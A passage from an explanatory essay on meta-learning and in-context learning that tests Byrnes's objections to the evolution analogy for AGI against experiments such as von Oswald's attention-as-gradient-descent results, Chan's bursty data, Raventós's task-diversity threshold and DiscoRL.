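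This is strong evidence that a trained network can learn a fairly complicated new task within minutes. It is weaker as a comparison with human learning, because some players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, and because the agent had trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, whereas the players had practised on 23 tasks. The phrase "human timescale" describes only how quickly the agent adapts to one more XLand task after that training.

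Nobody wrote the agent's procedure for exploring XLand, but the engineers worked hard on the conditions under which the outer loop could find it. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt, so the agent needed an attention mechanism, which let it look back over stored activations. Agents trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents trained on tasks that an automatic curriculum picked near the limit of their abilities. A larger network performed poorly unless a smaller, already trained one guided its early training.

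### Learning rules inside transformers

Language models use a design called the transformer, which relies on attention throughout. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues found that, in a simple case, such a network can learn in context by carrying out gradient descent in its activations.

Suppose the input contains N examples, each a pair (x_i, y_i), followed by a new x for which the network must predict y. A linear rule y = Wx links the pairs, and W is different in every input. An ordinary program could start from W = 0 and take one gradient step to reduce the squared error on the examples, which gives

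W = (η/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ,

where η is again the learning rate. Its prediction for the new x would then be

ŷ = (η/N) Σ y_i (x_i · x).

In an attention layer, each example supplies a "key" and a "value", and the new item supplies a "query". The layer compares the query with every key and adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches. If the keys are the x_i, the values are the y_i and the query is the new x, this sum is the one above, apart from the factor η/N, which the layer's weights can supply. The layer therefore outputs the prediction a model would make after one gradient step, even though the layer's own weights haven't changed.

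Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule y = 3x, and the new x is 5. With η = 0.4, which happens to give the exact answer for these examples, the layer computes 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 5 + 6 × 2 × 5) = 15. If the examples in the next input follow y = −2x, the same weights will produce a different prediction from the same x.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. So von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on a stream of freshly generated problems, with ten examples in each. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs of a different size from those in training. Apart from differences in how the same calculation was written, the weights also matched those the researchers had worked out by hand. Training also produced a suitable learning rate. With several layers,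 the network behaved as though it took several steps, and it learned to transform the data between steps so that it outperformed plain gradient descent.

This network is probably the clearest case of an inner learner that anyone has analyzed in detail. It also fits Hubinger and colleagues' term "mesa-optimizer", which von Oswald and colleagues use, because it reduces an error on the examples in its input. But it does nothing else, and it has no plans or aims outside the regression problem. A network can therefore be an inner learner, and even a mesa-optimizer, without posing the danger that the argument is about.

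How much of this applies to real language models is uncertain. The exact match requires a simplified attention layer without softmax, the step that ordinary transformers use to turn attention scores into proportions. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models learn in context by similar means, but expected their results to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Much of the follow-up work has also studied simple settings. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) cites one paper reporting that transformers learn a modified form of gradient descent and another, on linear models, reporting that they learn faster, higher-order methods. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024) studies the case of many gradient descent steps.

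Ordinary text rarely consists of pairs that follow a new linear rule. A language model could benefit from examples by copying patterns from earlier in the input, or by using the examples to identify which of the many tasks already stored in its weights to perform. It is well established that these models improve with examples, but the improvement alone doesn't show that they are working out something new.

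### Training language models to learn from their attempts

Large language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. More recently, researchers have begun to train it deliberately by applying the 2016 objective to language agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, a method that rewards an agent for its results across several attempts at a task. On the puzzle game MineSweeper, LaMer agents succeeded more often and tried a wider variety of moves than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

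*MAGE* (2026) does something similar for games against other players. One trial is a series of N games,

E = {τ_1, τ_2, …, τ_N},

against an opponent that does not change during the series. After each game the agent writes a reflection on it, which goes into a memory that it reads before the next game. Training rewards the result of the last game instead of the total, so early losses cost nothing if they reveal how the opponent plays. Grimmer compares a similar choice in MAML-style training to grading students on a final exam or on regular assignments. A system graded on the final exam can afford to explore more. In the eleven-lever problem, for instance, it could pull the informative lever on any of the first four pulls without losing anything.

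The larger difference from the earlier networks is that MAGE stores much of what it learns as written text. People can read this text, and developers could keep it after the trial ends, as continual learning would require. But people designed the cycle of playing, reflecting and rereading. Training improves how the agent uses that cycle, so training found only part of the learning procedure.

### How far the learned procedures reach

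Wang and colleagues tested their networks on lever problems that differed from the ones in training. Networks trained with odds of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25, did about as well at odds of 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on those odds, or slightly better. But in all these problems the two levers were linked, so that a failure of one was evidence for the other. When the levers' odds were independent, training on linked levers hurt performance, presumably because the networks still treated a failure of one lever as evidence for the other. Networks trained on independent levers did not exploit the link when there was one.

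Adaptive Agent had similar limits. It failed a task that human players could solve, in which the player must use one object as a tool to move another. That situation almost never came up in its training. When trained with at most six attempts per task, the agent stopped improving after 13 attempts. When the Adaptive Agents Team raised the maximum in training to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory, it kept improving for more than half an hour. The agent did benefit from demonstrations, although it had never learned from them in training. When another agent took control for the first attempt, it performed better on later attempts than it did without that help, though not as well as the demonstrator.

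So the second premise is true, at least for families of tasks close to those in training. Gradient descent can find a procedure that nobody wrote, and that procedure can handle new odds, new pictures and new combinations of objects while the weights stay frozen. None of these experiments produced a learner that could go from its training tasks to a field as different as bioengineering, which is the kind of leap Soares had in mind. In most of these tasks, the researchers also kept changing the answer so that a network could not succeed by storing it. Developers of ordinary AI systems have much less reason to do this.

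## When training produces learning and when it stores knowledge

An AI system that answers quiz questions on a biology textbook may have just learned the material by reading the book, or may have known it since training, and its score is the same either way. Byrnes bases an objection to the third premise on this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. A system such as a language model starts out with a great deal of stored knowledge, and the evolutionary argument needs training to make it a strong learner as well. Byrnes thinks storing knowledge competes with becoming a strong learner, because a system that already knows more has less to gain from learning.

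A simple formula shows how. Say the system already knows an answer with probability s and, when it doesn't, works the answer out from the book with probability r. Its expected score is

s + (1 − s)r.

If s is 0.2, improving r from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.60 to 0.68. If s is 0.95, the same improvement raises it only from 0.975 to 0.98. The size of these gains drives the gradient steps, so training does little to improve reading once the answers are in the weights.

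The formula is symmetrical, since an excellent reader also gains little from storing facts. Byrnes argues that developers can easily tip the balance only towards stored knowledge. They can do so by asking the questions without supplying the book, which is how he describes the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They could reward learning alone only with a task that prior knowledge doesn't make easier, and he doubts that one exists. Natural selection avoided the problem because the genome had no room for what an adult knows, whereas a network with a trillion weights has a great deal of room. Engineers could penalise storage, but the system would then lose knowledge that they wanted it to have.

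Prior knowledge can help in two ways, though. It can include the answer, which makes learning unnecessary, or it can make new material easier to learn, as knowing what a cell is helps with the next chapter. If the textbook describes an invented organism, s is zero however much real biology the system knows, and only r can raise the score. Whether training produces learning therefore depends a lot on how often it includes questions whose answers are not in the weights. One commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that GPT-3 could already read a thousand-word article and then answer questions about it, so training on ordinary text must encourage learning to some extent.

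### What kind of data favours learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the training data lead to in-context learning. They used 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A 12-layer transformer saw eight drawings with their labels and then had to label a ninth. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find the label there. But every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise it. In the remaining sequences, the eight drawings were random, so the network usually had to rely on labels it had memorised.

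The researchers then tested the two abilities separately. To test in-context learning, they used characters the network had never seen and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so guessing would score 50 per cent. To test *in-weights learning*, which means storing answers in the weights during training, they asked for the label of a familiar character that was not among the eight.

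A higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels, one of which applied throughout a sequence, also favoured in-context learning. The researchers were surprised that variation among the drawings of a character did too, apparently because it hampered memorising more than it hampered matching.

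In all of these experiments, one ability came at the expense of the other. Chan and colleagues got both only when some characters were much more common than others. They made the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to

1/x^α,

where a larger α means a more uneven distribution. With α = 1 and 12,800 characters, the ten most common make up about 29 per cent of all appearances. The network memorised those and could still learn new characters in context. It never memorised the rare ones. Words in natural languages follow roughly the same distribution, which offers a plausible explanation of GPT-3's ability. Common words are worth storing, but a minor character's name in a novel may appear 20 times in one chapter and almost nowhere else.

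The type of network mattered too. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned in context from this data. The recurrent networks of Duan and Wang had learned in context, but on tasks where the answer changed from trial to trial, so memorising it was useless.

### How many tasks it takes

If a network trains on a fixed set of tasks, it could in principle memorise them all. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how large the set must be before a network learns new tasks instead. Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The network saw up to 16 examples of the form

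y = w · x + noise

and had to predict y for a new x. Training used M different values of w, and the researchers tested the network on values outside that set.

Two ideal strategies served as yardsticks. The recall strategy keeps all M values in memory and averages them, giving each one the weight

p_i ∝ exp(−E_i / 2σ²),

where E_i is the sum of its squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This strategy gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The learning strategy is ridge regression, a standard method that estimates w from the examples without a list of candidates:

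ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X holds the x values, y holds the results, and I is the identity matrix. Suppose w is a single number that was always either 1 or 3 in training. On a new task with w = 2.4, the recall strategy settles on 3 however many examples it gets, while ridge regression approaches 2.4 as examples accumulate.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved much like the recall strategy and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it came closer to ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks moved the network towards recall, but above it, further training moved the network towards ridge regression, although recall would have given a lower training loss.

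This is a problem for Byrnes's argument, which assumes that training will store answers if doing so would score better. Above the threshold, stored answers would have scored better, but training did not produce them. Raventós and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some built-in bias towards the more general solution. Limited storage is probably not the whole explanation, because the network also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the recall strategy that they designed to imitate imprecise memory.

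The threshold depended on the network and the task. A smaller network crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the main network did not change its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. Doubling the length of w to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time, a modest increase given how much faster the range of possible tasks grows.

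It is hard to say where a large language model would fall on this scale. Greater capacity might raise its threshold, but its training data is also far more varied. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks, so nobody can simply count them.

### Learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used much the same set-up but trained for up to 50 million steps and made every sequence bursty, so the network never needed to memorise anything. In-context learning appeared and then slowly declined while the training loss kept falling. Recall of stored labels improved very gradually over the same period.

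Deeper networks lost the ability at about the same rate. More characters and a moderately uneven distribution each slowed the decline, but when α was 2, in-context learning never appeared. Only L2 regularisation, which also penalises large weights, seemed to stop the decline, but networks trained that way memorised little or nothing. Wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, and the researchers took this as a sign that the two abilities compete for space inside the network. They suggest that recall eventually replaces in-context learning because attention never matches a new drawing to an earlier one perfectly, so a stored label is slightly more dependable.

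These results are closer to what Byrnes predicted, but they came from small networks, and Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. Large language models released since then still learn from examples in their input, despite very long training. The variety of ordinary text may delay the decline indefinitely.

Later work has clarified when learning lasts. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence was generated from one of K tables, which listed the probability of each symbol following another. The network was not given the tables. It could use a sequence to identify its table and recall the rest of that table, or it could count what had followed each symbol so far and predict from the counts. Counting also works for tables not used in training.

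With fewer than about 94 tables, the networks ended up memorising them. With between 94 and roughly 7,000, they first learned to count and later switched to recalling the tables. With more than 7,000, the researchers expect the networks to keep counting.

The lower threshold comes from a race. Whichever mechanism starts to predict well first receives more of the gradient, and the other one stalls. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the development of the counting mechanism, the threshold doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling part of the network which table was in use, it rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store and tell apart. It is an extrapolation, based on the finding that the time before recall takes over grows roughly as

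1/(7,000 − K)².

By this formula, counting lasts about 12 times as long with 6,000 tables as with 3,500. The researchers could not rule out that networks with more than 7,000 tables would eventually memorise them.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar split in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With few training prompts, the error on those prompts falls almost to zero while the error on new prompts rises. With many training prompts, the error on new prompts falls throughout training.

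So Byrnes was right that stored answers can take the place of learning. Whether they do depends on how varied the data is, how long training lasts and which mechanism develops first. Varied data can be enough to produce a system that learns, even when the set of training tasks is finite.

### Conditions in agent training

Several features of a training environment should favour learning over storage. The most obvious is that tasks never repeat. Private information, such as the contents of one user's files, has the same effect because the weights cannot already contain it. Facts that change after the network has stored them also favour learning. Long episodes help because learning takes time to become useful. In the experiment with ten symbols, recognising a known table took fewer symbols than estimating a new one, so recall had its biggest advantage early in a sequence. Limited capacity also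 helps by making storage harder.

All of these conditions have to hold during training, because gradient steps cannot respond to anything that happens only in deployment. For example, a system's knowledge of current events goes out of date after release, but this does not train it to notice and correct the problem. To teach that, developers would have to include training tasks in which the knowledge stored in the weights is already wrong and the right answer is available from another source.

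Private information is probably the condition that current agent training meets best. An agent that repairs software has to read the code in front of it and run tests, and the error messages depend on what it has just done. Stored knowledge can't replace this information, so training rewards agents for picking up and using local facts.

It is harder to judge how much training tasks repeat, because companies rarely publish enough about them to show how varied they are. Developers commonly have a system attempt the same task several times, so that training can make attempts like the successful ones more likely, and they may return to the task later. Even different tasks share programming languages, libraries and methods, all of which are worth storing.

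*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests that memorisation depends on how training repeats data. The study tested networks that predict missing entries in a table from other rows in their input. When researchers trained such a network on a single task, repeating the same rows and questions, they detected memorisation in 5 of the 10 tasks tested. The signs weakened as training came closer to normal practice. *Contrast Matters* (2026) finds that the choice of examples in the input during fine-tuning affects whether a model stores the task, learns from the examples or just copies their labels.

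Agents now work through long sequences of steps, so the condition on episode length is partly met. But an episode usually ends with the task, so training gives an agent no reward for a discovery that would help only with the next task. LaMer and MAGE are exceptions because they reward results over several attempts or games, but in both, the memory covers only one task or opponent.

The condition on capacity is only partly met. Even large networks cannot store everything, and Chan's network never memorised rare characters. The pressure to learn from input is therefore likely to be strongest for obscure and local facts, and so narrower than the pressure on human ancestors.

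Together, these conditions should produce agents that are good at finding out what they need for the current task. They give much less reason to expect agents that build up general knowledge over many tasks, as the third premise describes.

### Whether a system can have both

Byrnes himself gives the example of a copied adult human brain, which starts with a large stock of knowledge and can keep learning. Such knowledge makes learning easier, so an adult who knows chemistry learns more from a new chemistry paper than a child would. We can include this in the formula by writing r as r(b), where b is background knowledge. More background may raise s, which reduces the reward for learning, but it also raises r. When a question has a new answer, more background raises r without raising s.

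The copied brain proves that such a system is possible, but not that gradient descent would produce one. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on that in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They studied how in-context learning fades in a two-layer transformer that saw two labelled characters and then had to label a third. To find out whether the network relied on its input or on stored labels, they swapped the two labels. Early in training it gave the swapped label, so it was using its input, but later it gave the label it had stored.

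The later strategy depended on the input as well as on recall. If the correct label was missing from the input, the network did barely better than chance. It had stored which label went with which character, but could use this only to choose among the labels in the input.

The two strategies also used mostly the same parts of the network. When the network switched from one to the other, its first layer changed and its second hardly did. The researchers then reshuffled the labels in every sequence, which made memorising useless. A new network learned very slowly from this data, but one that started with the second layer from the earlier training learned quickly. In this case, at least, being able to memorise had helped in-context learning to develop.

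In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a network only on data that required recall and saved its second layer at different times. Layers saved between about 10 and 32 million training sequences could support in-context learning, but earlier and later ones could not. The later ones had presumably become too specialised. They also found that putting an exact copy of the third drawing among the first two made in-context learning last, even though the network could still memorise. The copy removed the difficulty of matching different drawings. The same change made in-context learning last in a 12-layer network.

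*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares learning in context with training a model on the same data. On two tables, TabPFN, a network pretrained on many artificial tables, learned more from 128 rows in its input than a standard method did by training from scratch on the same rows. TabPFN's stored knowledge is about how tables tend to behave, so it helps the network learn from a new table but doesn't include that table's answers.

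The competition Byrnes describes between stored knowledge and learning therefore occurs only when stored knowledge can replace the answer the system would otherwise have to learn. Training can produce a system that stores a lot and learns well, as long as it keeps including questions that stored knowledge helps answer but isn't enough to answer alone. Language-model training already does this to a degree. We still don't know how far the learning can go, and none of these experiments tested learning that builds on itself for months.

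### Share and importance

The third premise is that a system would acquire *most* of its knowledge in deployment. This looks unlikely for anything trained like a current language model. Suppose a model trains on ten trillion words and then reads ten million words about one company. Even if it remembered all of them, they would amount to a millionth of its training text. To meet the premise, a system would have to start with much less knowledge or keep learning for an extremely long time after training.

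However, the amount of information a system acquires after training is a poor guide to how much that information matters. Those ten million words might be what enables the system to run the company's accounts. Another system could record temperatures for decades, until most of its stored data came from deployment, without becoming more capable. The engineer in Soares's example, who helped people reach the Moon, had also learned to walk, talk, recognise hundreds of faces and find the way home, so rocket engineering was perhaps a small part of what they had learned.

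The safety argument therefore requires only that a system learn enough after training to gain abilities its developers never tested, even if it learned most of what it knows during training. A small amount of new knowledge could be enough when combined with a lot of existing knowledge. This weaker premise is much easier to believe, but it also makes the comparison with evolution weaker, because a system that starts with nearly everything it knows is quite unlike a newborn child. Developers can examine most of the system's knowledge and abilities before release, whereas natural selection involved no such check on human culture.

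The amount of new information may still affect where the learning takes place. Another comparison in *When Thoughts Become Memory* tested predictions of air pressure around a wing section. A model trained on 128 example designs beat the in-context learner in every run, but with only 32 designs, the in-context learner won two of three runs. If this pattern is common, developers whose systems gather a lot of new information will have a practical reason to move it into the weights, and they would probably use a training procedure that people wrote.

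## Whether a search or engineers would supply the learning procedure

Byrnes thinks developers will probably keep updating an AGI's weights after release with a procedure that people wrote, in which case the system would lack the inner learner that the argument assumes. The competition between stored knowledge and learning is only one of the reasons he gives in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. Most of the others concern who designs the learning procedure. He doesn't offer this forecast as reassurance. He expects hard alignment problems whether search or engineers supply the procedure, and says he has no idea which would be safer.

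### Three ingredients and five cases

Byrnes takes the evolution analogy to have three ingredients:

1. People write and run an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work. The inner algorithm might, for example, plan by searching through possible futures without its developers knowing that it plans at all.
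3. The inner algorithm is the intelligent system by itself, and can answer a hard question while the outer algorithm is switched off.

Human evolution has all three, and Byrnes predicts that AGI will have at most two. If people do the design work, the search only adjusts settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate, in a program they understand. If the outer algorithm has to keep running, the result is *online learning*, in which a system keeps learning from each new piece of data while it is in use. Byrnes considers both plausible. What the system learns in the first five seconds of work on a question may be essential to the next five, so he means more by online learning than regular product updates.

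He then sorts the possible systems by how they come to understand the world.

| Case | How the system gets its knowledge | What belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It builds knowledge only while the outer algorithm keeps running | Online learning, including a person's learning within a lifetime |
| 2 | It starts from nothing and learns by itself; the outer algorithm then edits it and starts it again | Human evolution |
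| 3 | As in case 2, but developers usually carry its knowledge over to the next version | A search over settings, with a store of knowledge that people designed |
| 4 | It starts with knowledge that people built in, and extends it by itself | Again a search over settings |
| 5 | It starts with knowledge that the outer algorithm built, and extends it by itself | A copied adult brain; in part, a pretrained language model |

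Human learning appears in cases 1 and 2 because the line between the outer and inner algorithms can go in two places. In case 1, the outer algorithm is the brain's inborn way of learning, and the inner one is a person's current stock of ideas and habits. In case 2, as in the evolutionary argument, the outer algorithm is natural selection and the inner one is the brain.

Byrnes thought GPT-3 only partly fitted case 5, because he didn't think it could extend its knowledge indefinitely without further training. He says the analogy has its best chance in case 5, where his own argument is weakest.

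Byrnes dismissed cases 3 and 4 because someone has to design the store of knowledge as a separate part, which already determines much of how the system works. A commenter replied that a search could copy pieces of a learned brain into the next generation without that design. Byrnes answered that if knowledge and the learning procedure are mixed together, it is hard to know which pieces to keep and which to edit. Randomising different pieces and watching what breaks might show which are which, but he expected this to take a lot of resources and be unreliable.

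### The record of human design

Byrnes first argues from history that engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics and built prototypes, rather than breeding flying machines over many generations. Researchers on artificial photosynthesis work the same way. He says people also invented, understood and programmed every well-known learning algorithm.

He also explains the pattern by arguing that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and has to reflect many details about the shape and colour of trucks. Search suits learning algorithms less well, because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and are based on a few simple principles, such as the expectation that something seen once will turn up again.

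One commenter thought the comparison with aircraft was unfair, because machine learning already relies on enormous automated searches and aircraft design never did. Byrnes conceded some of this. The more damaging objection was that GPT-3's in-context learning was a learning algorithm that a search had produced. The commenter suspected that Byrnes was in effect defining a learning algorithm as one that people understand, which would make his claim true by definition. Byrnes added a note saying that in-context learning wasn't the right kind of learning to make an AGI by itself. He may be right, but in saying so he gave up the claim that no search had ever found a learning algorithm. Adaptive Agent and the attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues analysed have since made that claim even harder to defend.

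Another commenter objected that the post ignored the "Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Byrnes reads the lesson as advice against programming in facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, not against writing learning algorithms. He says that people wrote the learning algorithms in all of Sutton's success stories, and that people also invented the transformer. This is a fair reading of the examples, but people also design learning rules by hand, and researchers have tried to replace those with learned ones.

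### Learning rules that a search discovered

The commenter who raised the Bitter Lesson cited 2021 work by Co-Reyes and colleagues, in which an evolutionary search arrived at temporal-difference learning. In this standard method, a system adjusts its forecast of future reward towards the forecast it makes a moment later. Byrnes was unimpressed because he calculated that the search had supplied at most 104 bits, enough to pick one formula from about 2 × 10³¹ candidates. That formula then had to go into what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a set of candidates that could include existing methods.

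*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) had already gone further. Its search produced an entire update rule, covering what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team presented a much stronger successor, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. The project's web page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), explains how it works.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a loss function that determines how an agent's predictions and rewards should change its weights. DiscoRL computes the loss with a second network, the *meta-network*, whose own weights start out random. Let θ be the agent's weights and η the meta-network's. In simplified form, the agent learns by

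θ′ = θ − α × (∂L_η/∂θ),

where L_η is the loss that the meta-network computes and α is a step size. The outer loop then estimates J, the agent's performance after learning, and changes the rule to raise it:

η′ = η + β × (∂J(θ′)/∂η).

Suppose θ is a single number that starts at 0, the agent's score is −(θ − 10)², and the rule moves θ by 4η. With η = 1, the agent reaches θ = 4 and scores −36. The slope of the score with respect to η is positive, so the outer loop raises η, but it does not set θ directly. At η = 1.5, a new agent reaches θ = 6 and scores −16.

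Oh and colleagues ran this process on a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all sharing one meta-network. The agents also made extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. After training, the researchers found that these predictions captured information such as upcoming large rewards and how varied an agent's future choices would be.

The search that produced the first version of the rule, Disco57, used 57 Atari games. The researchers then used Disco57 to train agents in two other families of environments, which they added to the search for a second version, Disco103. They also tested both versions on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several hard benchmarks. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and data than those in the search, and it improved as the search covered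 more, and more varied, environments. All of these environments had a single agent. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), which compares Disco103 with a hand-written rule, treats as an open question how such a rule copes with a teammate who is learning at the same time.

The search found the content of the loss and the meaning of the extra predictions. People built the outer loop and decided that an agent should have a policy and predictions, that it should learn by gradient descent on a loss, and which environments it should learn in. The search did much more than tune a few readable settings, because the rule it found is a neural network that nobody can write on one line. But the rule is much less opaque than the product Byrnes had in mind, since the engineers know which part does the learning and when it runs.

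DiscoRL is structurally closer to human evolution than language-model pretraining is. Its outer loop corresponds to natural selection, the rule it discovers corresponds to the brain's inborn way of learning, and each new agent's training corresponds to a lifetime. This is case 2, which Byrnes thought impractical for AGI. But engineers use DiscoRL's rule to train a system, and they could stop using it before release.

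*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) presents a system that keeps using its discovered rule in deployment. The system repeatedly plays simple two-player games. After each match, a frozen meta-network changes the weights of a small network that controls the player's choices. A commenter on Byrnes's post had predicted that training would eventually shape how a system updates its own weights. Besides activations and human-written weight updates, there is therefore a third possibility, which is weight updates made by a discovered rule. So far this has been done only on a tiny scale, with people deciding what information the rule receives.

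Search can also produce rules that people can read. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare several ways of finding learning algorithms, including evolving opaque functions and asking language models to propose code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes how Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve, a program that uses language models to evolve code, to find new learning methods for games with hidden information. Engineers could inspect such a method before using it, even though they didn't devise it.

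### Searches with very long episodes

Byrnes objects that case 2 would take too long. A child needs years to develop common sense, and an early AGI algorithm would barely work, so he expects each run from scratch to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. He thinks programmers would look at each result, form a theory about what had gone wrong and fix it themselves, rather than wait through decades of such runs while a search made one small edit after another.

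A search that takes one month per round can complete 120 rounds in ten years. If each round tests 1,000 variants and keeps the best, it supplies at most log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits, so the whole search yields at most about 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes. Byrnes contrasts dozens of bits with the many gigabytes behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. A commenter agreed that weak progress in meta-learning was bad news for this approach but drew a milder conclusion, that producing AGI this way might take 10³³ operations instead of 10²⁸, which is 100,000 times as many but not impossible.

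The 150-byte figure applies only if each run returns just a score. DiscoRL's outer loop gets more information than that, because it calculates a slope for every weight in the meta-network. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project modelled on DiscoRL, reports that DiscoRL's agents trained for 20 to 200 million steps, and that the search reached its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion across all games. That equals only 3 to 30 full agent lifetimes per game. If each lifetime lasted a month and all the games ran in parallel, a search of this length would take between three months and two and a half years.

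The search might therefore finish in a tolerable time, but it would probably take too much computation. Across 57 games the search used the equivalent of 171 to 1,710 lifetimes, and a lifetime for an advanced system would be a very large training run. The obvious way to reduce the computation is to search with short lifetimes and apply the resulting rule to long ones. DiscoRL's success with larger agents and more data is encouraging, but nobody has shown that a rule found in short games would be good at things that matter only over years, such as keeping a growing body of knowledge in order.

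In a related argument, Pope says no developer would divide computing power between an inner and an outer loop the way evolution did. At two updates a second, he estimates, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Selection then shifts the species' genes slightly, and most of what the individual learned disappears. He gives the example of MAML, whose original version used 10 to 40 times more computing power in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop's work and got about the same performance. DiscoRL shows that a two-level search can still be worthwhile if engineers reuse the resulting rule many times, but its ratio between the two loops doesn't come close to evolution's.

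None of this applies to case 5, because gradient descent improves a language model after each batch of text and doesn't have to wait for the model to gain experience.

### Solving the same problem twice

Byrnes argues against case 5 that developers would have to solve the central problem of AGI twice. Gradient descent would have to build an ever-growing understanding of the world in the weights. The trained network would then have to do the same in its activations, by a method nobody understands. He expects developers to manage the first, struggle with the second, and realise they could leave gradient descent running.

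In the discussion under his post, Byrnes compares a network's activations to the way a person instantly understands a "banana hat" by combining two familiar ideas. He doubts that anyone could learn linear algebra that way, because it involves too many new concepts that build on one another. A commenter replies that an AI system could write what it learns into an external memory. Byrnes answers with the example of a new bicycle mechanic, who picks up thousands of connected facts about chains, gears and how they feel when something is loose. Notes could hold all of these facts, but as the notes grow, a reader gets bogged down and misses things, while a trained brain recalls the relevant fact unprompted.

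A second commenter also found two parallel stores of knowledge strange. A system might have English in its weights from training and French somewhere else from deployment, and an error learned in training might remain in its weights even after the system read a correction. The first commenter didn't find this absurd, since adults seem to learn languages differently from children and, according to one theory, sleep moves the day's experience into the synapses. They expected developers to alternate between training and deployment, with each deployment lasting days or more.

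Byrnes also guessed that activations could hold much less information than weights. Dwarkesh Patel gave figures that complicate this in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a 2025 interview with an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. The activations it keeps for each token of input take up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times more. At two bytes per weight, the stored activations would outgrow the weights after some 440,000 tokens. But as with the synapses in a regular grid, activations can take up far more space than the information in them requires. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most 17 bits, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes lays out what the model already had in a convenient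 form. Storage space is therefore unlikely to limit learning in activations. The structure Byrnes describes in the bicycle example may well be the limit.

The two solutions may also have more in common than he assumed. In von Oswald and colleagues' simple case, the procedure inside the network was a form of gradient descent. Language models acquired in-context learning without anyone trying to solve the problem a second time. His argument remains stronger for knowledge that has to keep building on itself, which the evolutionary argument requires.

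### The cost of running an algorithm inside a network

Byrnes finally argues that a learning algorithm hidden inside a network would run slowly. Programmers and compilers fit an ordinary program's instructions to its job, so a program that sorts a list uses a chip very differently from one that splits a sound into frequencies. But networks of the same design make the chip do almost exactly the same operations, even if one predicts words and another plays a video game.

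If a search needs a memory but runs in a network built to multiply matrices, it may have to imitate the memory with matrix multiplications, even though the chip has real memory. Byrnes expects such workarounds to reduce efficiency by several orders of magnitude, in addition to the compute needed for the search. Some algorithms would avoid this penalty. For example, the update rule of one kind of Hopfield network, a model of memory, happens to match a transformer's attention step, so it would run efficiently in a transformer. But he believes AGI will need several quite different parts, as AlphaStar did, and that at least one of them would be poorly suited to the network and slow down the rest.

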